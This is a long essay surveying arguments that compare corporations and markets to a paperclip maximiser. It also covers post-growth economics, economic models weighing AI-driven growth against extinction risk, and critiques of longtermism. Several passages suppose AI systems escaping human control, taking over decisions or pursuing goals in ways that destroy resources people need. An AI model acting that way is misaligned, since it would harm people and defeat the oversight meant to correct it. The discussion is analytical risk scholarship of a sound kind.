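In his view, corporations are superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had needed to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than choose its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat the rest of the world in a game where his opponents cooperated over the internet.

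To illustrate the difference, suppose a company with 10,000 employees has to translate a million pages of technical manuals. One translator working at ten pages a day would need 100,000 working days, or about 400 years. If all 10,000 employees can translate, they would finish in ten days. Now suppose the company has to do a calculation with 1,000 steps, each of which takes a person one day and depends on the result of the previous step. This would take about four years whether the company used one employee or all 10,000, because only one could work at a time. A machine no smarter than the employee but a hundred times as fast would finish in ten days.

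Inventing a strategy falls between these extremes. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, supposes that individual people's ideas have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If a company collects one idea from each employee and always picks the best, that idea will score about 150 on average with 100 employees, 165 with 1,000 and 177 with 10,000. (Miles quotes lower scores from his own simulation, but they flatten out in the same way.) Going from 100 employees to 10,000 multiplies the wage bill by a hundred but improves the idea by less than a fifth.

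Miles thinks that even this overstates what companies can do, because colleagues tend to have the same ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. A committee of good Go players would probably have rejected a move that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator took the move for a mistake, but it more or less won the game.

AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website, describes the same limits using three of Bostrom's terms. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, a collective superintelligence combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence thinks better. Corporations come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves that term for something far more powerful than any existing group. A company can engineer a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops, but it can't write an operating system in a minute, however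 many programmers it hires. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

These replies show that corporations lack important abilities that a machine might have, but not how much those abilities would help. A machine's speed helps most with work that consists of thinking. It would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow its patients for two years. People disagree about how much a superintelligence could achieve by thought alone, and the history of corporations cannot resolve that disagreement.

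### The people inside the company

Yudkowsky's other argument is about motives. He grants that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have sometimes behaved psychopathically towards the outside world, but says that everyone who works for a tobacco company would object to being turned into paperclips. Staff and directors also have interests of their own, so an executive may turn down a profitable scheme for fear of prosecution. If an executive had a rival company's chief executive murdered, for example, the company would get most of the benefit and the executive would run most of the risk. A company also has to deal with governments, the public and other companies, all made up of people who are as clever as its own and think at the same speed.

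Control of corporations relies heavily on these facts. A court can fine a company, but it can also imprison the directors, who will want to avoid prison however much the company stands to gain. Miles adds that companies react slowly enough that even governments can sometimes keep up with them. A paperclip maximiser would have no directors to prosecute, and copies of it might cooperate perfectly instead of quarrelling as colleagues do. Stross's seat belt example is therefore poor evidence that regulators could restrain a superintelligence, though it is good evidence that they can sometimes restrain the companies trying to build one.

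Yudkowsky's list weakens Stross's argument less than it first appears to. The corporations in Stross's speech are no cleverer than Yudkowsky says they are, yet they still buy influence over the laws meant to restrain them. If an organisation with only human intelligence can do that, even though its members have moral scruples and something to lose, an AI might escape control long before it met every threshold on the list. The reader who observed that organisations rule the world anyway had made this point. On this reading, the comparison gives defenders of AI safety another reason to worry.

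### Competition in Marx and in "Meditations on Moloch"

A market resembles a paperclip maximiser even less than a company does, since nobody runs it and it has no plan. Yet it can push every company in it towards conduct none would choose. In 1863, 26 firms in the Staffordshire potteries, Josiah Wedgwood & Sons among them, asked for a law to limit working hours for children. They wrote that they deplored the evils of the existing system, but that no agreement among manufacturers could prevent those evils. Marx cites the petition as evidence that the treatment of workers does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist".

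He found an even better example in Blackburn, where mill owners agreed in 1871 to shorten working hours for a fixed period. The richer owners used the lower output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones, who then begged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

Marx writes that capital is no more troubled by the "final depopulation of the human race" than by the chance that the Earth will fall into the sun. He was describing workers who died young from overwork and whom employers replaced with people from the countryside. In his view, capitalists behave like speculators in a bubble, who all know the crash will come and hope it will ruin somebody else. He concludes that capital will be reckless with workers' health unless society compels it to be careful.

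Scott Alexander described the same mechanism at length in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), three and a half years before he attacked Chiang. The title refers to a god of child sacrifice, whom the poet Allen Ginsberg used as a symbol of a civilization that devours its people. Many readers of Ginsberg take Moloch to stand for capitalism, which Alexander considers a big part of the meaning but not all of it.

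Alexander imagines rats that arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. Some rats then give up art to look for food, and fewer of them starve. After some generations no rat makes art, and any that took it up again would die out. The rats are no better fed than before, because all their competitors have made the same sacrifice. Alexander calls this a multipolar trap. People compete for one thing, someone finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value, and everyone else has to follow or lose. He gives fourteen examples. A factory owner who would like to pay garment workers more can't, because cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Countries arm because their neighbours do. Cancer cells outgrow the healthy cells around them and eventually kill the body they live in. In some milder examples, competition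 only stops people from fixing a system they all dislike.

Alexander and Marx agree that greed is not the explanation, as Alexander himself noticed. He wrote that he knew very little of Marx but thought that people who summarize Marx as "capitalists are greedy" do him a disservice.

Marx and Alexander disagree about where the compulsion comes from. Marx ties it to capitalism, one historical system. He observes that production has grown in many kinds of society, and cites Indian peasants who owned their land and tools and whose economy expanded without any capitalist accumulating anything. For Alexander, capitalism is one case of what happens wherever competition is intense enough and unrestrained. He says that markets are ruthless for the same reasons that nature is. A Marxist will recognise this as naturalisation, because a story about rats makes the garment trade look like a fact of biology,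 even though people, unlike rats, have passed laws on working hours.

But evidence supports Alexander's wider claim. The Soviet Union abolished private capital and still ran a nuclear arms race with the United States for forty years. Ending capitalism would remove the competition that trapped the potters, but rival states could still race to build dangerous machines. Marx's narrower account also has an advantage, because it identifies what has to change. If the owner must expand because rivals will otherwise undercut him, a law that binds all the rivals removes that pressure.

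Alexander lists four things that limit these traps: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and workers, and coordination, chiefly through enforceable agreements. He expects technology to weaken all of them. A coffee plantation has to treat its pickers tolerably as long as it needs them, but a robot that picks coffee would end that need. He thinks coordination fails because a country that restrains itself will lose to others that do not.

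The Factory Acts suggest that he is too gloomy about this. British mill owners made the same argument in the 1840s, when Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day. Many evaded the law by moving workers in and out of the mill in shifts that no inspector could follow, and claimed that nothing else could preserve Britain's industrial supremacy. In Stockport, an inspector rejected a shift scheme proposed by a cotton spinner named Eskrigge. Eskrigge then sat as a magistrate, acquitted another spinner who had used the same scheme, and introduced it in his own mill. In 1850 Parliament closed the loophole in exchange for a slightly longer working day. In 1860, according to Marx, the cotton trade was more prosperous than it had ever been. One industry in one country does not prove that competitors can always survive restraint, but it does show that they sometimes can, even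 when they have insisted otherwise.

Alexander's remedy is to end the competition. He hopes that people will build a superintelligence, which he calls a Gardener, that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every rival. Marx put his trust in workers who forced Parliament to act, a method that, unlike Alexander's, has been tried. If several companies are racing to build the Gardener, the one that spends longest making sure it shares human values is likely to finish late, so by Alexander's own reasoning the winner will probably be a company that hurried.

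### What the comparison can prove

The Staffordshire potters deplored their industry's treatment of children but continued it. Their case shows that a system made entirely of people can pursue a goal in ways that many of them reject and may be unable to stop from inside. Anyone who argues that people will obviously control AI because people make it has to explain why the same reasoning fails for companies and markets.

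People have lived with corporations for centuries, but those corporations had staff who would refuse to kill everyone, rivals of equal strength, and no way to think faster than their employees, so their record does not show that a superintelligent machine would be no worse. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to infer from corporations that superintelligence would be harmless, because a precedent does not make a thing safe. He also says that critics who call corporations "the real danger" are changing the subject unless they first show that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. Stross did argue that it was unlikely.

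The comparison also doesn't prove that a machine would be worse. Yudkowsky ends his list of differences by saying that a paperclip maximiser, unlike a company, is motivated to kill all humans. That is true by the definition of a paperclip maximiser, but whether anyone will build an AI with such a motive is the point in dispute. Corporations show that something people create can act against their wishes, but finding out whether an AI is dangerous requires examining that AI.

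## Economic growth as the goal that makes AI dangerous

Post-growth economists accept that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and argue that the pursuit of growth makes this more likely. They add this to three earlier objections to pursuing GDP growth in rich countries: growth uses up energy and materials, extra income does little for people who have enough, and growth rates have been falling for decades anyway.

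In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo calls the danger "the apex of growth mania". He works for CASSE, an American group that campaigns for an economy of stable size, and sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana. In June 2026 Bloomington adopted a resolution for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. Rollo says it was the first city to do so. He takes his account of how AI could kill everyone almost entirely from defenders of AI safety such as Yudkowsky. He argues that companies run this risk in pursuit of growth, because a machine that could do any job around the clock would earn them enormous returns.

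### Pueyo's thought experiment

*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo 2018) develops the argument in much more detail through a thought experiment. Pueyo supposes that engineers have solved Bostrom's problem, so machines reliably pursue the goals that the market sets them. He also supposes that governments are neoliberal, by which he means that they see their main task as supporting markets and otherwise leave them alone, and that technology is so advanced that firms face hardly any technical obstacles.

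Pueyo first assumes that firms grow as fast as they can. He draws on economists who explain this by something like natural selection, in which fast-growing firms take over more of the economy than slow ones, whatever the people inside them want. So no programmer has to give a machine the goal of growth, because firms whose machines pursue it will crowd out the rest.

He next assumes that a firm's growth depends on its retained earnings, which are what remains of its output after wages, dividends, interest, taxes and the cost of worn-out equipment. Every payment to a human being therefore slows the firm's growth.

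Suppose two firms each have £200 million of capital and produce goods worth £100 million a year. The first spends £60 million on wages, £10 million on new equipment and £10 million on tax, and pays its owners £10 million. It keeps the remaining £10 million and grows by 5% a year. The second has automated some of its work and has no owners to pay. It spends £50 million on wages and, like the first, £10 million each on equipment and tax, so it keeps £30 million and grows by 15% a year. After 20 years at these rates, the second firm will be about six times as large as the first.

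Pueyo then considers each payment in turn. Owners are useful because they decide where to invest, but automated systems already carried out half or more of American share trading when he wrote. A firm that belongs to nobody, or to other firms, can pay households nothing. In his account, senior managers lose their jobs because machines think better than they do. Manual workers may last longer, since human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while machines need scarce metals. But machines tailor advertising to each person, which makes people want to buy more and so work more, and wages fall to subsistence level. If machines become cheaper than people at everything, wages fall to zero. Governments negotiate taxes with the firms and gradually automate their own decisions.

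People in this economy have little money to spend, so firms sell mostly to one another, building machines that build machines. Pueyo grants that this production serves no purpose, but selection does not require one. He describes the outcome as an order in which humans are "either absent or exploited for no purpose".

Greater energy efficiency makes the problem worse, because firms that seek growth use the savings to make more products. Economists call this the rebound effect. Bostrom had suggested that even a tiny share of an astronomical GDP would make everyone rich. Pueyo answers that this depends on the price of what people need. Suppose a family's income rises tenfold, but firms want farmland for other uses and bid up the price of grain a hundredfold. The family can then afford only a tenth of the grain it used to buy.

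This is Marx's M–C–M′ continuing after capitalists are gone. Pueyo himself mentions the Marxist expectation that workers will displace the bourgeoisie as the bourgeoisie displaced the aristocracy. He thinks AIs are better placed than workers to do this, because the bourgeoisie won by processing information better.

The least convincing part of Pueyo's argument is the fate of the owners. A neoliberal government protects property above almost everything else, so it would defend shareholders' right to sack the directors and take the profits. Firms can also grow on investors' money, as AI companies have done, and investors will not fund a firm that never intends to pay them. Pueyo replies that people who lived off such firms would be parasites, and that parasites in nature survive only by breeding fast. But pensioners live on an income without working because the law protects their claims.

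Pueyo's optimism depends on the hope that the rich will support a different economy once they understand that machines will replace them too. They have less reason to do so if they expect to keep their shares.

His remedy is to change which firms succeed. He likes the "common good balance sheet", which scores a firm on its social and environmental record so that customers and governments can favour firms with high scores. It could also score the danger of a firm's software. Under such a system, the firm that pays decent wages in the example of the two firms would win orders, reversing the pressure.

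### Can a machine inherit the goal of growth?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply Pueyo's argument to present-day AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that people cannot align AI with human values until they align the economy with those values. If a company develops AGI in an economy that seeks endless growth, they write, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligence with that goal might treat humans as another resource for its expansion.

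They do not explain how the economy's goal of growth would become an AI system's goal. A company that wants to grow does not necessarily build that goal into its products. Developers train a language model to predict text and then reward it for answers that people or automated tests rate highly, and this scoring does not include GDP.

An AI could still acquire the goal of growth in several ways. It could learn the goal from text by people who admire growth, though its training text also includes Aristotle, Buddhist scripture and papers on degrowth. A company could give its AI the goal by telling it to raise sales every quarter. Customers could keep the models that earn them the most and drop the others, which is the selection Pueyo describes. The last two are plausible, but both depend on what companies do with AI, and neither follows simply from training it in a capitalist country.

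A machine also does not need a growth goal to be dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe several ways besides the paperclip scenario in which a powerful AI could cause extinction. It might pursue a version of human welfare that leaves out fresh water and divert the water to other uses. Or it might value something lethal, such as an addictive drug that produces bliss. An AI built in a country with a perfectly stable economy and assigned to restore forests could decide to plant trees on the farmland people need for food.

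O'Neill and colleagues make a stronger case about the companies. They describe firms in an arms race whose incentives (competition, profit and speed) conflict with safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which helps it finish first, and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the chance of doom. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. But the model's remedies include merging firms and giving them ways to commit to caution. A government could try both without giving up growth, and mergers would strengthen the large companies that O'Neill and colleagues want to turn into non-profits.

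Growiec and Prettner also explain how growth could lead to extinction better than inheritance does. They argue that people will hand decisions to AI because it cuts costs, and that firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that do not. In their model, slow human decisions hold the economy back, so explosive growth requires an AI takeover. Without a takeover, the model has no risk of extinction from AI, and growth is 1.75% a year. A society content with that rate, or with no growth, would have much less reason to give up control. This argument works whatever goal the machine has, because people's own desire for growth leads them to surrender control.

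### Machines that stop at enough

O'Neill and colleagues propose satisficing as the main remedy, which means getting enough of several things instead of as much as possible of one. Each threshold must be met separately, so plentiful electricity does not make up for a lack of clean water. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut diagram. Its inner ring marks the least that people need, and its outer ring marks the most that natural systems can bear. Humanity now exceeds seven of nine planetary limits while billions of people lack essentials. O'Neill and colleagues find a paperclip disaster harder to imagine if an AI's task is "getting us into the Doughnut" than if it is maximising GDP.

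An AI given the goal of keeping humanity inside the Doughnut, where everybody has enough within the planet's limits, could also be dangerous, though the case is harder to make. One simple way to meet that goal is to have far fewer people. A machine that ruled this out would still need to keep humanity inside the Doughnut despite droughts, wars and voters who want cheap beef, and the surest way would be to take permanent control. Bostrom's AI that endlessly checked its 32 paperclips also had a limited goal. If the Doughnut's thresholds left out something that people need, a powerful machine might let it run out, as in the fresh water example.

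Satisficing removes one danger of maximising GDP, the incentive to keep building factories, because a machine gains nothing from another factory once GDP has reached its threshold.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest capping the energy that data centres consume or the computing power available for AI (a "compute budget"). A cap has an advantage over greater efficiency because it prevents the rebound effect. It would also slow the development of more powerful systems, but judging by their own figures, a fixed cap would probably not stop it. Between April 2022 and April 2024, the size of the smallest model that could pass a standard test of knowledge halved about every three months. At that rate, a computer with room for one such model would have room for about twelve a year later. The trend rests on only five models, but if anything like it continues, governments would have to keep lowering the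 cap.

O'Neill and colleagues also want companies to build tools rather than agents. A tool helps a person solve a particular problem, while an agent makes decisions on their behalf. They endorse a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. This is their proposal that bears most directly on extinction, since a system that pursues no goals of its own has no use for more resources. But it came from research on AI safety, and a government could require it in a growing economy. The economic argument explains why companies will resist, since they can charge more for a machine that replaces an employee than for one that helps her.

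O'Neill and colleagues suggest that AGI could make a planned economy workable. It might identify people's needs better than current institutions, work out how to meet them with the fewest resources, and offer citizens a range of plans to vote on. This conflicts with their preference for tools, because a system that identifies everyone's needs and drafts every plan would have great influence over the vote, and citizens would struggle to check its work.

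### Rivalry in a world without growth

Governments want powerful AI for reasons besides GDP, and the Soviet arms race showed that their rivalry does not depend on private capital. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI even though they acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe, and models this as a game in which each side tries to move first. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that opposes the race, attributes it to an unstated assumption that a state can control AGI and that the society with the most AGI will be the most powerful.

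That assumption may be mistaken. *Against racing to AGI* argues that countries which race out of self-interest underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits and neglect the alternatives. If so, governments could stop racing once they recognised their own interests, without changing their economies. O'Neill and colleagues suggest either nationalising AI development or placing it in an international laboratory like CERN. Only the international laboratory would help stop the race, because a national one would be another competitor.

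Naudé (2023), in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, thinks countries would find it harder to cooperate if they stopped trying to grow. An economy worth £100 that grows by 2% a year has an extra £2 to hand out after a year without taking anything from anyone. If the economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense. Naudé calls this a zero-sum society and believes that the West has been moving towards it since the 1970s. He points to trade wars, growing hostility to migrants, and a fall in Americans' trust in their government from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019. He also accuses the degrowth movement of short-termism, because he thinks humanity will need new technology to reduce the risks to its survival.

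Naudé writes about degrowth in general and mentions AI only as a possible rescue or threat. But his argument is a problem for anyone who wants post-growth countries to govern AI together, because countries that fight over a fixed amount of wealth are unlikely to share a laboratory.

His evidence is weaker than his logic. Income per person in the United States has more than doubled since 1970, so Americans have been quarrelling while growing richer on average. Vietnam and Watergate also damaged trust in government. A slump in an economy that depends on growth differs from a plan to live without it, much as losing a job differs from retiring. Naudé cites Soviet pollution as a warning against degrowth, but Soviet planners were obsessed with raising output, so their record is better evidence that a state can pursue growth as recklessly as any company.

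Stagnation may also make AI more tempting. A government that has promised voters rising incomes but has seen growth slow for decades will find it hard to turn down a technology that might revive growth. Post-growth economists would say that governments should therefore stop promising rising incomes.

### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Post-growth economists accuse mainstream economics of taking growth for granted. The work of Charles Jones of Stanford is a good test of this charge because he studies growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks when people should stop using an AI that makes them richer but might kill them.

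In Jones's simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the normal American growth rate. It also has a 1% chance each year of ending human existence, a figure Jones says he made up for illustration. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. If humanity survives, it then permanently keeps the standard of living it has reached.

A risk of 1% a year accumulates, because each year multiplies the chance of having survived by 0.99. That chance is 90% after ten years, 82% after 20, and 67% after 40. In Jones's notation, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk, and consumption grows over that time by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the growth rate.

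Deciding whether to run the AI for another year requires comparing consumption with life. American estimates value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of yearly consumption. The AI raises consumption by 10%, so society should switch it on. But as people grow richer, each further increase in consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth. In general, society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of death.

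How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure it with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of wealth can break through. The answers differ enormously:

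| Curvature (γ) | Years of running the AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the extinction risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the first year of running the AI brings a loss equivalent to 12% of consumption and a gain of only 10%. Society should then never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature of the utility function.

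Jones also considers an AI that carries a one-time extinction risk at the start and then makes everyone infinitely rich. With a γ of 2, society should refuse the AI if the risk is above about 7%. Well-being today is 6 on a scale that ends at 7, so even infinite wealth can raise it by only a sixth. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to about 30%, because extra years do not lose their value as extra consumption does.

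In much of Jones's model, the right decision is to give up growth, so he does not take it for granted. Post-growth economists could use the model themselves. Their claim that more income does little for people who have enough amounts to a high γ. A high γ leads to great caution, so they would reach the results in Jones's lower rows, though by different reasoning.

The charge has more force against the assumptions Jones holds fixed. The alternative to his infinitely productive AI is ordinary growth of 2% a year, which continues forever without danger or environmental damage. Everyone has the same income, so redistribution cannot make anyone better off. Jones does note that poor people would accept a larger gamble than rich people, because they have more to gain from growth. A post-growth economist would reply that the rich could raise poor people's incomes without risking anyone's life. The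 model also has a single planner who weighs everybody's interests, whereas in the real world companies keep the profits and share the risk with everyone else.

Jones acknowledges that the planner also cannot spend money on making AI safer. Jones (2025) considers that spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

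### What economists have added since

Jones is no longer the only researcher to model society as choosing its level of risk along with its growth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the growth models and treats those of this kind as a separate strand of research.

Growiec and Prettner belong to this strand and reach even more cautious conclusions. They ask what chance of immediate extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. With growth of 10% a year and future well-being discounted at 1% a year, they find that people should accept a 40% chance if γ is 1, which is close to Jones's result. If γ is 2, they find an acceptable chance of six in a million, compared with Jones's figure of about 5%.

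Most of this gap comes from how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their figures imply that people start with about 47,000 times the consumption they need to survive, as if someone on $47,000 a year could live on one dollar a year. With a γ of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. People do not behave as though life were worth this much, since they accept the small risk of death in crossing a road to reach a cheaper shop. Jones's 5% is therefore the better guide, though it is still well below the 10–25% risk that, according to Growiec and Prettner, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI gave in interviews.

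Growiec and Prettner come closest to the post-growth view when they consider an AI that has the same goals as people but cannot revise them. Rapid growth might have unforeseen side effects, such as pollution or a loss of purpose, and the risk of extinction would rise along with consumption. People who noticed this could spend more on safety or slow down, but the AI would carry on because its goals were fixed before anyone knew about the problem.

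Politicians have begun to use this research. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture given at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh argues that markets reward capability more than safety. A company can sell a more powerful model, but much of the benefit of a safer one goes to its rivals and to people not yet born, who cannot pay for it. "We are often better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe," he says. He proposes that governments consider how every new technology affects the risk of extinction as well as GDP, because doubling GDP would not be worth doubling that risk.

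A Marxist or a post-growth economist could accept nearly all of this. They would disagree with Leigh's remark that the central question is not whether progress is good, because "Of course it is." He thinks the problem is the mix of innovations, which public policy can correct while the economy keeps growing. He cites work by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which growth can even reduce the risk by providing money and technology for protection. O'Neill and colleagues would doubt that companies in a race will spend the money that way.

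Whether slower growth would make AI safer depends on what people do with the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends on how far developers go, not how fast. If they reach the same level of capability more slowly, the first danger has longer to accumulate and the second stays the same. An economy that shrank but continued its AI research at half speed could therefore end up less safe.

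Slowing down helps if researchers use the time to learn how to make models safer. Gan's main scenario, which takes its figures from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 8% if the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original path while using its spare computing power for more safety research. This holds even if the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years.

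*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people without asking what it would gain by doing so. Gan's model also assumes a race between developers. The developer can delay by no more than a year because a rival would then catch up, but the model doesn't include the rival or any way to negotiate with it. In the model, the developer always builds the most powerful system eventually, whereas post-growth economists want citizens to decide whether anyone should build it.

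## Critical theorists on longtermism and existential risk

Jones asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting for economic growth, and compared what people would gain from AI with the danger to their own lives. Longtermists also count everyone who might live after them. They hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and they did much to make human extinction an academic subject. Their best-known philosophers are Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who all worked at Oxford. Technology billionaires have paid for much of the research.

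Two of four critiques by critical theorists include a substantial claim about the economic order. Alice Crary argues that longtermism protects that order, and a group of critics drawing on Jürgen Habermas argue that warnings of extinction serve companies and governments competing for advantage. The other two critiques, by Asher Kessler on time and by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods on mortality, mention capitalism, but their main arguments do not depend on it.

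### Counting people who do not exist yet

Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, takes longtermism's three premises from MacAskill: future people matter morally, there could be very many of them, and people today have a duty to benefit them. Governments already act on the first premise when they mark nuclear waste so that it will not poison people born centuries from now.

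Longtermists compare actions by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that because extinction would prevent so many lives, reducing its probability by even a tiny amount could plausibly have a very high expected value.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion to spend, and malaria bednets save one life for every $5,000. Bednets would then save 200,000 people. The foundation could instead fund research that lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the research would save 80 lives on average, far fewer than the bednets. But Bostrom estimates that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives (ten thousand trillion), even if nobody settles in space or becomes a digital mind. Counting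 those lives, the research would save 100 million on average, 500 times as many as the bednets.

*Philosophy Against the Present*, an essay critical of longtermism, reports a similar calculation by Greaves and MacAskill, in which $100 spent on AI risk does as much good as saving a trillion lives. The essay's figures multiply to ten billion lives, which would still make the good done by spending on bednets look trivial by comparison.

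Nobody can measure a change in risk of one in 100 million, or even be sure of its direction. If the research raises the risk by that amount, the expected loss is 100 million lives. Kessler notes that much of the AI company Anthropic's initial funding came from three wealthy supporters of longtermist causes. These funders may have done enormous good if the company makes AI safer, or enormous harm if it has mainly sped up the race between developers. A larger estimate of the future population raises the stakes of their decision but is not evidence of which outcome occurred.

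Bostrom's definition of existential risk in *Existential Risks* covers lost potential as well as extinction. He would count it as an existential catastrophe if people lived contentedly on Earth for as long as it stayed habitable but never spread through the galaxy or improved on their biology. Much of the criticism concerns this second part of the definition, which a person can reject and still want to prevent extinction.

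### Donors and the economic order

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the biggest funders of longtermist work, and FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's main organisation. Journalists accused longtermists of flattering rich donors and ignoring where the money came from. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, calls this criticism "correct as far as it goes" but "desperately incomplete". In her view, longtermism would be just as corrupt if every donor had obeyed the law.

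Crary traces the problem to effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, which advises people how to do the most good with their time and money. To compare benefits across the world, effective altruists try to judge well-being from what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Crary argues that injustice can't be recognised from this viewpoint, because recognising it requires knowing who did what to whom. For example, villagers who know that a mine upstream has poisoned their river may spend years trying to close it while their children die from the water. An effective altruist would see deaths that cheap filters could prevent. The filters, which the mine's owner might even have paid for, would save lives but leave the mine open.

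Crary finds the same pattern in Ord and MacAskill's writing on climate change. They consider cleaner energy, geoengineering and international agreements to cut emissions, all of which leave existing "socioeconomic arrangements" in place. She thinks that serious action will require new values and substantial social change, and that billionaires do not want to hear this. She concludes that longtermism has succeeded because it is compatible with the arrangements that brought humanity to the brink of catastrophe, which lets its donors see themselves as saviours of the world instead of asking how they got rich.

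Crary draws on several critics of effective altruism, including the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued early on that it neglects institutions. She also builds on Kieran Setiya's criticism of MacAskill's "moral mathematics", but thinks he treats longtermism as a mere set of ideas rather than an ideology with material effects. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes her description of effective altruism as "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". Her essay on longtermism never mentions capitalism, but a book she edited with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen, which Kessler quotes, locates the injustices in "existing capitalist societies".

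Effective altruists reply that nothing in their method prevents them from supporting social movements. This is true in principle, since anyone who had estimated the benefits of abolishing slavery in 1800 would have arrived at a huge number. In practice it is hard to say how much good a particular campaign will do, so they fund things whose benefits are easier to measure, such as bednets. But if longtermists will pay for research that might lower the risk of extinction by one in 100 million, they cannot turn down a political movement because its effects are too uncertain.

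Crary is also right that concentrating on extinction makes other disasters look small. If a climate disaster killed 4 billion people but the survivors recovered, the deaths would equal 0.00004% of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. By that calculation, the disaster would be no worse than a one in 2.5 million chance of extinction. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even fifteen degrees of warming, and Crary finds it chilling that he is so casual about it.

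Crary says much less about AI. She asks why a "deviant robot takeover" should be a bigger priority than the climate, and suggests that AI merely looks like a problem longtermists have the tools to solve. That might explain their interest, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Her account of the economic arrangements behind the climate crisis could apply to AI companies too.

### What longtermists do with the past

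Kessler argues that longtermism's disturbing conclusions come from how it relates the past, present and future. For the past two centuries, the dominant view of history was a belief in progress. People who held it looked to the past for proof that humanity was improving and expected the future to be better still. The historian François Hartog thinks "presentism" has replaced this belief in the West, where people now expect catastrophe and can see little beyond the present.

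Longtermists think the future could be immensely good or might never happen, and that people alive today will decide which. Ord compares humanity to someone on a crumbling ledge at the edge of a precipice. On this view, the present is uniquely important, but most people living now matter mainly for their effect on later generations. Kessler quotes a 2013 doctoral thesis by Nick Beckstead, who later ran FTX's charitable fund. Beckstead found it plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries produce more innovation. He has since added a note that he does not think lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable. The past matters least of all to longtermists, and Bostrom called its worst catastrophes "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

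Kessler draws on Walter Benjamin, a German critic who wrote his *Theses on the Philosophy of History* in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis. Benjamin argued that people who believe in inevitable progress treat its victims as debris. He wanted historians to bring what the victors had discarded into the present, where it could dispel the impression that history had to turn out this way. Kessler proposes starting with the Codrington Plantation in Barbados, where the labour of enslaved people helped enrich All Souls College, Oxford. Derek Parfit, whose work on future people longtermists built on, was based there. Kessler also suggests studying the seizure of Indigenous land for space exploration.

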